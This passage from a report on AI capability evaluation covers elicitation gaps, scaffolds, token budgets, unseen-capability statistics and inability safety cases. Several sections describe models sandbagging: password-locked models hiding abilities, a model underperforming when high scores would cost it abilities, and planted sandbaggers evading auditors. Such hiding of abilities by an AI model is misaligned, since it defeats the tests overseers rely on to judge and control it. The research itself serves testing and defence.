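The theorem also assumes that the compiler, a small amount of assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware work correctly. Murray and Sewell (2013) describe an extension of the proofs to the machine code, which removes the need to trust the compiler. The assumption about hardware is harder to remove. Murray and colleagues give the example of a new processor with extra registers that the kernel neither reads nor clears. One partition could leave information there for another, and the proof might still hold, because its model of the machine does not include the registers.

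In January 2018, researchers disclosed a weakness of this kind, called Spectre, in most modern processors. To save time, these processors predict what a program will do next and start doing it early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces can remain in its cache and affect how long later operations take. By timing those operations, another program can infer secret data. Processors that work this way had been in wide use for about two decades before the disclosure.

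The seL4 theorem excludes timing, so Spectre did not refute it, but Spectre showed how much can depend on the assumption about hardware. In a simple model of a processor, an instruction that a program never reaches has no effect. Someone could correctly prove in such a model that a program never reads a password, while the real processor reads it after a wrong guess. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019), a presentation about seL4, lists this kind of speculation as a threat to address. According to the blog microkerneldude, seL4's developers have been working on a systematic way to prevent timing leaks, which they call time protection.

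### Where the comparison with agents stops

A list of covert channels can be complete only for a particular description of the system, and the same is true of a list of an agent's abilities. Researchers added Spectre to the list of channels by understanding existing hardware better. Users may likewise discover an ability in an agent that has not changed since its release.

Agents are a harder case. Researchers studying covert channels were looking for one kind of outcome, information reaching someone whom an existing security policy barred from having it. Even so, after decades of work, they could prove the absence of channels only for small systems and with timing left out. An agent can bring about far more kinds of outcomes, and usually nobody has written down which of them are unacceptable.

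Channel capacity also has a unit, unlike ability in general. Engineers can compare a capacity in bits per second with the size of a secret to calculate how long a leak would take, and they can estimate the joint capacity of several channels by adding their capacities. An agent's success rate is also precise, but only for one task. If an agent reports attendance correctly 95% of the time and writes a passable motet 10% of the time, adding those figures doesn't measure its total ability or predict how well it would do at a third task. Two abilities can also combine to produce something that neither provides alone, as in Spera's three-capability example.

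A capacity limit, like a proof about permissions, still holds when the model changes, but it reveals little about the model's skill. If the choir limited its agent's messages to 100 bits per second, it would not learn whether the agent could write a motet, and a short one in compact notation would take only a few minutes to send.

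## How much do capability tests miss?

The only direct way to find out whether an agent can write a motet is to ask it for one. If the result is bad, the tester has learned how the model performed with one particular prompt, set of tools, number of attempts and amount of computation. Changing any of these might have led to a better motet, so a test score is normally a lower bound on what the agent can do. Testers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to draw out a model's best performance, and the "elicitation gap" is the difference between that best and the performance they recorded.

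Scores can also be too high. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) mentions a customer-service test whose official agent had worked examples that overlapped with the test. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI agents, recommends in its guidelines checking for memorised solutions and lucky guesses. A score is a lower bound on what an agent can do only after testers have removed successes like these.

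### Early estimates

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared five kinds of technique for improving a model after its initial training: tools, prompts, scaffolds (the software that organises a model's work), ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for further training. Researchers had tested these techniques on different benchmarks, so Davidson and colleagues converted the improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is how many times as much training computation a model would need to do equally well without the technique.

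Most of the gains were above 5, and some were above 20. Asking a model to reason step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks, although it made answers about ten times as expensive. Having a verifier rate 100 candidate solutions and submit the best gave a gain of more than 26 on a mathematics benchmark, at 200 times the running cost. Any extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other researchers' papers and had little confidence in any single one. They also did not know how much the techniques would add when combined.

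A few months later, METR (2024) measured the gap directly for OpenAI's GPT-4, using 195 tasks such as building a simple web server. With a basic scaffold, the raw model, trained only to predict text, completed 5% of them. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, completed 30% with the same scaffold. METR then added better tools and had the agent generate eight possible actions at every step, with a model trained on human ratings choosing among them. This raised the score to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement came from OpenAI training the model to follow instructions and act as an agent, after which METR found it hard to add much more.

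### Prompts and scaffolds

Details in a prompt that are unrelated to the task can lower a model's performance. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Models may also respond as if they were in a different situation. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), GPT-5 often ended an automated test by offering more help, although there was no user.

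*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds with five models on 139 questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. One scaffold was a simple loop, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a complete plan before acting. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between the best and worst scaffolds. A software defect had stopped some runs, and counting those as failures reduced the difference to 14 points. The difference for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points.

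On the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from the structured scaffolds, contrary to Starace's prediction that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. Some of that gain may have come from tools, because the simple loop used a different tool to reach the web.

Small tests can exaggerate the differences between scaffolds. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 26.7 points. The test had only 15 tasks, so the difference was four tasks, and random variation alone could account for about two of them.

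Results for Claude Opus 4.5 show that a scaffold's measured benefit depends on the comparison. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that the model solved 45.9% of the software problems in SWE-bench Pro with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. METR, however, found that Claude Code did no better than METR's own simple loop on the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an agent can complete about half the time. In repeated statistical resampling of the results, Claude Code came out ahead 50.7% of the time. The two findings are compatible because the tasks and the rival scaffolds were different. METR also points out that people mostly use Claude Code interactively, while METR's tests run without any human input.

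*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, found that developers' own scores for Claude and Gemini models were only 2–4 points higher than scores from an open scaffold. It also found that a minimal scaffold with well-chosen functions can do nearly as well as a full-featured one. Tests that use a bad scaffold can therefore miss much of what a model can do, but making a good scaffold more elaborate often reveals little more.

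### Tools

Tools can give an agent abilities that no prompt would bring out of the model alone. Toolformer, one of the systems that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, had 6.7 billion parameters and learned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It outperformed GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on benchmarks for mathematics and factual knowledge. Learning to use the tools took about 0.1% of the computation of the original training.

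If the choir tested its agent without the interpreter, it would be testing the model's mental arithmetic. That may be a fair test of an agent that will never have an interpreter, but it underestimates one that can get an interpreter later. Greenblatt and colleagues add that further training cannot reveal how much a model would gain from a new tool. Testers must supply the tool or a good substitute, and they cannot supply a tool that nobody has built.

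### Attempts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied the effect of repeated attempts. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks and let them submit up to 999 answers in each run. In half the runs, the feedback showed whether each answer was right, and in the other half it confirmed only that the system had saved the answer.

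Answering repeatedly raised the share of problems the models solved on every benchmark. The gain ranged from 6.4 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions in many subjects. On that exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the models learned whether they were right and 9.3 when they did not.

A run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. This happened particularly often on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Counting only the first or the last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks. The appropriate count depends on who will use the agent. A user who can check each answer, for example by running a program, benefits from every attempt. A patient with a medical question usually can't tell which of several answers is right.

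### Computation per attempt

Testers usually limit how many tokens, or fragments of words, a model can read and write in a run. McFadyen and colleagues allowed far more tokens than published tests typically do. On FrontierMath, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average, although this test had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points. The gains were only 1.3 points on TerminalBench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, both software benchmarks, and 0.3 on HealthBench.

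The software benchmarks gained so little partly because their usual budgets are already large, at roughly 7 million and 16 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a much larger improvement on these two benchmarks, about 25%, when the budget was raised from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

Small token budgets affect long tasks most, so an agent that fails a long task may only have run out of tokens. For 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a skilled person would take. Agents needed thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute and millions for one that takes an hour. In one simulated network exercise, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

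These are some of the larger gains that researchers measured or reported in 2025 and 2026:

| Model | Test | What changed | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Low to high elicitation effort | 33% to 62.2% | Pimpale and colleagues, cited by Starace |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | Standardised scaffold to Claude Code | 45.9% to 55.4% | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* |
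| Claude Opus 4.7 | GAIA, harder questions | Worst to best scaffold | Up 28 points | Starace |
| Six models, average | Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million tokens | Up 11.9 points | McFadyen and colleagues |
| Leading models | AISI's cybersecurity tasks | 2.5 million to 50 million tokens | Time horizon from about 2 to 14 hours | AISI |

The time horizon in the last row is the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, a stricter measure than METR's. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, because AISI's longest task takes 12 hours.

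### Further training and hidden abilities

Testers can't easily judge how well elicitation works if they don't know a model's true ability. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this problem by deliberately hiding abilities in models, so they knew what was there to find. In their terms, a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out, and exhibits it if it performs well with the prompt it receives. A prompt that includes a French dictionary would not be reasonable for a translation test, because it would supply the ability being tested.

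Researchers trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The weaker behaviour represented what a tester might see, and the performance with the password showed how much was hidden. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password, on tasks that included programming, mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions.

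Training on a few good examples usually recovered the hidden performance. For tasks with long answers, one example was often enough to recover most of it, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one subject could also unlock others, even when they had different passwords. Poor examples recovered less performance, no matter how many were used.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried rewarding correct answers without showing the model any examples. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming but worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward. The limitation would matter for a model whose hidden abilities exceed its testers' own, because nobody could write good examples for it to learn from.

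Abilities hidden in other ways may be harder to recover than those hidden behind a simple password. In a small experiment, models that had hidden their abilities from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned to hide them later. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that recovering an ability from an easily unlocked model may show only that the lock was weak. The paper introduces models that are harder to unlock by prompting or training. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also uses tougher test models, whose internal activity changes along with their answers when the password is missing.

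### Models that underperform on purpose

A model sandbags when it hides its true abilities in a test. A developer could train it to do this, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' high emissions from regulators. A model might also do it for its own reasons after recognising a test, or because an attempt to remove a dangerous ability failed.

In *Propensities Please* (2026), researchers further trained the model Kimi K2.6 and placed it in a scenario where high scores would lead to the removal of some of its abilities. They showed that a model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform, if it believes that oversight is effective. This is evidence of a tendency but does not establish that the model underperformed on any particular test. The paper notes that sandbagging is hard to detect because it means performing below an ability that may be unknown.

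Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used a game between two teams to test whether underperforming models can be detected. One team prepared five models, two that underperformed on some tests and three that were honest. It also gave some of the five odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the other team. The second team had to identify the underperforming models. It had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers and internal activity and to try different prompts, then 80 more in which it could also train the models.

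After the first phase, the detectors had classified only one model correctly. They suspected all three honest models and were confident that only Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers, was fit for release. Trying different prompts, including Bible verses, had misled them because some seemingly irrelevant prompts raised honest models' scores as much as the sandbaggers'.

In the second phase, they trained models on a single correct example from the test itself. Cedar's scores rose sharply, which exposed it, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly. They ran out of time to try this on the one test where the other sandbagger, Oak, was underperforming. Later analysis found that it would have raised Oak's score there by about 35 points. Training on examples from other tests did not expose Oak, because it underperformed so selectively. Training the models to stop refusing requests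 did not expose it either, though Taylor and colleagues note that this had recovered hidden abilities in earlier experiments, including those by Hofstätter and colleagues in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), often with training data closer to the tests.

Training on one example also raised an honest model's score by 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. In noughts and crosses, it brought most models close to a perfect score, because the opponent always played the same way and the example showed a winning sequence of moves. Training can therefore teach a model something new as well as uncover what it could already do.

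This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether a model was sandbagging. It matters less to someone who wants to know what the model can do, because they need the higher score and don't have to explain the lower one. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training on the test's own tasks to remove possible sandbagging. They caution that their results come from ten models over two games, and that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for their own reasons.

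### Rules for testers

METR's guidelines from 2024 address a practical difficulty, which is deciding how much effort to put into elicitation before accepting a failure as real. They divide failures into three kinds:

- **Spurious failures** have an easy, general fix. If the choir's agent fails because a bug cut off its instructions, the tester should fix the bug and run the test again, or count the run as a success.
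- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, for example when a model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. Testers should try to overcome these on a separate set of practice tasks, but should let any that remain in the final test stand.
- **Trade-offs** have a fix that helps on some tasks and harms others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one that never checks may make more mistakes.

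At the end, the testers should declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, another team would then try to beat the score, which would test the declaration and directly measure the remaining gap. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is a checklist whose steps include establishing a baseline, running a pilot study, fixing serious failures and trying the prompting techniques that could help. Researchers also report unsuccessful attempts so that colleagues do not repeat them. AISI also considers who might misuse a model, because people differ in skill at elicitation and in how much computation they can afford. The elicitation gap may be much smaller for an amateur than for a well-funded group.

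### Do the gains level off?

If more effort stopped raising the score, a tester could argue that little was left to find. There is some good evidence that scores do plateau. Scores for the GPT-4 agents that METR tested in 2024 levelled off by 500,000 tokens. In 2026, METR raised Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and its preliminary time horizon barely changed. On HealthBench, scores for all six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off within 16,000 tokens. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets helped on a test of offensive cybersecurity but did not meaningfully improve results on a defensive one.

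The evidence against a general plateau comes mostly from cybersecurity. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes work with the company Irregular, reports that many earlier models levelled off quickly, but that from November 2025 newer ones could benefit from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the same increase, so a plateau in one model is weak evidence that its successor will plateau too.

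McFadyen and colleagues treated a model's score as flat if it was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this standard, all ten models tested on a set of short cybersecurity tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, and all six tested on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million. On TerminalBench, increasing the token budget by about a third raised scores by an average of 1.3 points. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points. The same calculation for SWE-Bench Pro gives about 1 point.

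Differences between tasks probably explain part of the disagreement. AISI suggests that computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and less when feedback is weak or absent. This would explain the HealthBench result but not METR's, since agents can also check their work on many software tasks. AISI acknowledges METR's finding and leaves open whether the pattern extends beyond cybersecurity.

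Gains from a larger budget can also shrink without stopping. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system kept improving, but after a certain point each tenfold increase added less than the one before. Using the budget for several independent runs then worked better than extending a single run. An eleventh independent attempt has one chance in eleven of beating the best of the first ten, so fresh starts keep producing better results even when a long run has slowed down.

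On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend continued, reaching 60% would take about 2.4 billion tokens. AISI's most expensive runs at the 50-million limit cost less than $60, so an attempt of this size would cost less than $3,000 at the same rate. Many testers would find this too expensive to repeat across hundreds of tasks, but someone interested in a single task might well pay that much.

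A curve may also flatten because the test has run out of difficult tasks. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on its longest short-form cybersecurity tasks, even with 2.5 million tokens. On the 20-hour network exercise, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off, apparently because it could get no further. Mythos Preview also levelled off, but probably because it had already completed most of the steps.

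Even a plateau at a low score on a difficult test shows only that more of the same kind of effort does not help. A password-locked model would presumably keep imitating the weaker model however many tokens it received, so its scores would level off at the weaker model's level. None of the prompts that the detectors tried restored Cedar's performance, but a single worked example did. A tester who wants to rely on a plateau therefore has to vary the method as well as the budget, and should include training on the task itself.

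## Can abilities nobody has tested be estimated?

Elicitation can raise a model's score only on tasks that someone has thought to set. The choir might test its agent on averages and motets for a year without checking whether it can predict which singers are about to leave. Nobody can list abilities nobody has thought of, but statisticians have worked since the 1940s on estimating how much a sample has missed.

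### Counting what appeared only once

An ecologist who has trapped insects in a forest may want to know how many species the traps missed. This is the unseen-species problem, and most of the evidence comes from species caught only once or twice. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts how Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted applied the same reasoning to Shakespeare in 1976. They treated his known works as a sample of his vocabulary and concluded that he could well have known at least 35,000 words that don't appear in them.

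In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good showed how to estimate a related quantity, the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), the method came from his work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If testers run an agent 1,000 times, sort the outcomes into kinds, and find 12 kinds that occurred once, the chance that the next run produces a new kind of outcome is about 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

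If any one of the 1,000 outcomes had come last, it would have been new only if its kind appeared nowhere among the other 999. This is true of exactly 12 outcomes. If the order of the runs makes no difference, the next run therefore has about a 12 in 1,000 chance of producing a new kind of outcome.

If the agent then handles 10,000 similar requests a day, about 120 will have outcomes of a kind that the tests missed. The estimate does not show what those outcomes are, whether they are harmful, or how many kinds there are. A separate formula, Chao1, gives a lower bound on the number of missed kinds. It is the square of the number of kinds seen once, divided by double the number seen twice. With 12 kinds seen once and six seen twice, the tests probably missed at least 12 more.

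The 1.2% is also uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the error from *N* independent observations is at most 1/*N* + 2.42√(ln(80)/*N*). For 1,000 runs that is 16 percentage points, so the true chance could be as high as 17%. Typical errors are much smaller, but guaranteeing an error of at most one point would take about 257,000 runs.

The answer also depends on how finely testers sort the outcomes, because they have to decide what counts as one kind before they can estimate how many kinds are missing. If every new wording of a message counts as a new kind, almost every run produces one. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), the estimate stayed near 100% when the sorting was very fine. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) found a similar effect in motion-sensor data. Dividing 14 activities by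 the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement produced 78 categories, and a larger share of the data fell into categories with few examples.

### Deciding when to stop testing

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies these methods to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds enormous numbers of altered inputs to other software to find flaws. The "species" are the paths that inputs take through the code. In one example, a fuzzer tested a library that reads JPEG images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the next input had about a seven-in-a-million chance of taking a new path. After 24 hours, that chance had fallen below one in a million. No input had crashed the library, and a crash would have counted as a new species, so the same figure was also an upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause a crash.

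Böhme then ran the fuzzer on six programs, ten times each for 100 hours. The estimates of the total number of paths generally became more accurate over time, but some runs looked nearly finished when they were not. One run on the JPEG library levelled off at about 2,000 paths, then jumped to about 2,500 after some 65 hours. Such jumps can happen because the fuzzer saves inputs that reach new code and builds on them, so one lucky input may lead to many more paths. The estimates also cover only inputs that this fuzzer could produce from its starting files.

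A tester who estimates the chance of a new kind of failure after every run, and stops as soon as it looks low, will sometimes stop because of a lucky streak. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for AI agents that allows for this. Before each run, an imaginary gambler bets that the chance is below some limit, such as 10%. The gambler loses money when a new kind of failure appears and gains a little when none does. If the chance is really 10% or more, the gambler can't expect to profit, so winnings of 20 times the original stake justify 95% confidence that the chance is lower, no matter when the tester checks.

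They tried the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions of people using coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 categories. Certifying that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. That is a modest assurance for so much testing, because at most about a fifth of the sessions contained any failure, new or already seen. The experiment also drew its "future" sessions from the same collection as its test sessions, so conditions could not change between them.

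### How many theorems does a model know?

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, estimated how much language models know but have not yet mentioned. They asked each model 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems, and 3,000 times for 50 human diseases. They checked the answers against reference works, merged different names for the same item, and counted how often each item came up. They then used a smoothed version of the Good–Turing method to predict how many more items would appear if they asked 100 times as many questions.

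| Model | Items | Found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | Theorems | 868 | 1,064 |
| GPT-4o | Theorems | 702 | 1,189 |
| Llama 3 70B | All human diseases | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Mistral 7B | Anatomical diseases only | 489 | 1,723 |
| Mistral 7B | All human diseases | 859 | 1,276 |

GPT-4o named fewer theorems than its predecessor, but its estimated total is higher because more of its answers were rare.

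The researchers tested their predictions by hiding part of the data. The predictions were accurate when the hidden part was up to three times as large as the rest, which is far short of 100 times. Böhme cites a proof that such predictions can be reliable up to a limit that grows with the logarithm of the sample size. For 600,000 requested theorems, the limit is about 13 times the sample. Beyond the limit, estimates can contradict each other, as they do in the two rows for Mistral. Its estimated total is 1,723 for anatomical diseases but only 1,276 for human diseases, even though all anatomical diseases are human diseases. The theorem estimates for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash contain the same kind of contradiction.

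Clearer instructions also raised both the number of theorems found and the estimated total. The total is therefore an estimate of what one particular prompt would eventually produce, and it misses any theorems the model would name only if prompted differently. Asking for theorems one branch of mathematics at a time might well produce many more. Naming a theorem is also easier than using it, and the researchers say they have no good way yet to count less clear-cut kinds of knowledge, such as proof techniques.

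### Letting one model test another

Testers can have a model look for untested abilities instead of estimating how many there are. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025), one model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject". The scientist receives a sample of earlier tasks and writes a new one, with instructions and a way to score the answer. It discards the task if it is too similar to existing ones. Otherwise the subject attempts it several times, and the result goes into an archive.

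With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, at about ten cents per task. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues that the researchers could not find online, but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. Human reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks valid and mostly agreed with the automatic scores, which were slightly too generous. Agreement was weaker on very difficult tasks, where a surprising ability is likely to show up.

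After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of the scientist's proposals still counted as new, so the search was far from finished. When the researchers made Claude 3.5 Sonnet the scientist and kept GPT-4o as the subject, the same number of rounds produced 2,873 new tasks, although GPT-4o's abilities had not changed. The number of tasks therefore depends heavily on which model is the scientist and on how different a task must be to count as new. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists. Their experiments covered only written tasks with a single reply, not what an agent might do with tools over many steps.

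### Forecasting rare behaviour

A behaviour that someone has named may still be too rare to appear in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimated how likely such behaviour is to appear when a model answers far more requests than testers can try. A model's replies vary, so even a request it nearly always refuses may have a small chance of succeeding. The researchers measured this chance for each request in a small sample and examined how the highest values rose as the sample grew.

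They found that the highest success rate among the requests often grows in a simple pattern as the number of requests increases. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests succeeds once in 10,000 tries (10⁻⁴) and the riskiest of 1,000 succeeds once in 1,000 (10⁻³). Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 should succeed about once in 180 tries, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 49. The method fits this pattern to the ten highest success rates in the sample.

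When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. A simpler statistical model's forecasts were too low 72% of the time. The researchers assumed that later requests would come from the same source as the sample, and did not include users who change their approach after seeing how the model responds.

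*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of rare events in stages. For instance, if a tenth of prompts produce a long reply, a tenth of those produce a very long one, and a tenth of those an extremely long one, then one prompt in 1,000 produces an extremely long reply. Each stage concentrates on prompts that passed the previous one, so the method can estimate small probabilities with as few as 200 evaluations. It generates its prompts at random with the help of a second model's vocabulary, and changing the second model substantially changed the estimates. Eshra and colleagues therefore treat each probability as a property of the tested model and the source of prompts together, and warn against reading it as a forecast for real users. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains a model so that its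 worst results on many tasks are easier to forecast from a few.

### Predicting results on new tasks

Another possibility is to measure a model's general abilities and use them to predict how it would do on a task it has never tried. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social science. A language model rated 16,108 questions on each scale, from 0 to "5 or above". A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly. If a question demands level 4 on a scale where a model's ability is 2, the model will probably fail.

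The researchers used these ratings to predict the results of 15 models. They scored the predictions by how often a question that a model got right had received a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The average score was 0.84 for questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for entirely new benchmarks. On new benchmarks, the predictions became less accurate, most of all for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

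Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to gaps in the data. Some combinations of demands were missing, and few questions were too hard for the best models, which often succeeded even at level 5. The data therefore do not show where the strongest models begin to fail, which is a serious limitation for anyone trying to show that a model lacks an ability. Few of the tasks required the kind of interaction that agents engage in.

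*Agent psychometrics* (2026) makes similar predictions for coding agents by adding a value for the model to a value for its scaffold. This worked very well for new pairings of familiar models and scaffolds, but the paper recommends treating predictions for an unfamiliar benchmark as a rough first estimate. Adding two values also cannot represent a scaffold that helps one model much more than another, a pattern Starace found on a different kind of test. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) uses results from 497 combinations of models, scaffolds and settings to predict how hard a task will be before any agent attempts it. All these methods can reduce the number of tasks testers have to run, but someone still has to describe each task.

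### When future trials differ from past ones

Good–Turing estimates and forecasts of rare behaviour assume that future trials will resemble past ones. Predictions from ability scales assume that success will depend on a task's demands as it did before. Both assumptions are reasonable for a fixed system with a steady stream of similar users, but they can fail for agents in at least three ways.

A new tool changes what a run can produce. Suppose the choir's agent gets an internet connection after its 1,000 test runs and uses it in a tenth of later runs. The 1.2% estimate still applies to the other nine-tenths. At worst, every run that uses the connection produces something new, and the overall chance is 0.9 × 1.2% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 11%. If the choir doesn't know how often the agent will use the connection, it can't calculate this limit. Li, Hays and colleagues can correct for a change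 in the mix of tasks by giving more weight to tasks that will become more common. But they need to know how much more common those tasks will be, and the correction fails for tasks that had no chance of appearing in the tests.

A skilled user chooses requests deliberately. The password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues built would look weak in almost any random sample of requests, because hardly any requests would contain the password. But someone who knew the password could unlock the hidden ability every time. The estimated chance of one in a million measures how likely other people are to find the ability by accident, not how hard it is for a skilled user to use.

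An agent that searches for solutions can learn from earlier attempts, as Böhme's fuzzer did. Suppose a result requires three steps, each of which works once in 100 tries. An agent that must start over after every failure succeeds about once in a million attempts. If it can save each successful step and continue from there, it needs about 300 tries on average. A tester who watched a thousand attempts that each started from the beginning would probably see no success and might wrongly conclude that the result was practically impossible.

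A high estimate is still useful, because it shows that the testers' list is incomplete even under the conditions they tested. They can then do more tests on the tools or types of request that produced the most one-off outcomes. A low estimate can help a developer decide whether to release a version to a group of users, provided the test requests came from people like them. Last season's tests are a fair guide to next season if only the secretary uses the choir's agent and the requests hardly vary, but a poor one if the choir puts the agent on its public website, where anyone could deliberately look for things it had never been asked to do.

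## What evidence would justify saying that an agent lacks an ability?

Ruling out one named ability is easier than estimating how many unnamed ones remain, because testers know what to look for. But if they don't find it, they still have to show that their search would have found it if the agent had it.

Engineers in other fields set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use and setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. Some of the arguments it describes depend on restrictions around the system or on its good behaviour. An inability argument depends on neither, so it should hold even if the developer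 released the system to the public without any restrictions.

### The premises of an inability argument

In the version that Clymer and colleagues give, the argument has six premises:

- A red team (people who look for ways to make a system cause harm) has identified strategies by which users or the system itself could cause the harm.
- The team has designed proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them cannot carry out those strategies.
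- The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the tasks.
- Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has at these tasks.
- The system will go on failing throughout the deployment window, the period for which the developer proposes to run it, even if it learns or people modify it.
- The red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and the system are.

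Testers use proxy tasks because trying the real activity would be dangerous. In one example, the real activity is earning money online and spreading copies of itself, and the proxy task is opening an account on a website for small paid jobs. Failing the proxy task shows that an agent can't do the real activity only if the proxy is easier than that activity or a necessary part of it. Suppose testers want to show that an agent can't compose a motet. Writing a four-bar melody would be a good proxy task, since an agent that can compose a motet can presumably write four bars. Writing a fugue would be a bad one, because an agent might fail at fugues and still write decent motets.

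Showing that fine-tuning reveals a model's full ability is harder than it looks. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, give the example of a model that solves physics problems best by simulating them. If testers train it only on exact mathematical derivations, it will probably stop simulating, and its score may understate what it can do. The training examples should also closely resemble the test, which is easy to arrange for multiple-choice questions but perhaps impossible for an agent, because a long run may lead it into situations that none of the examples covered.

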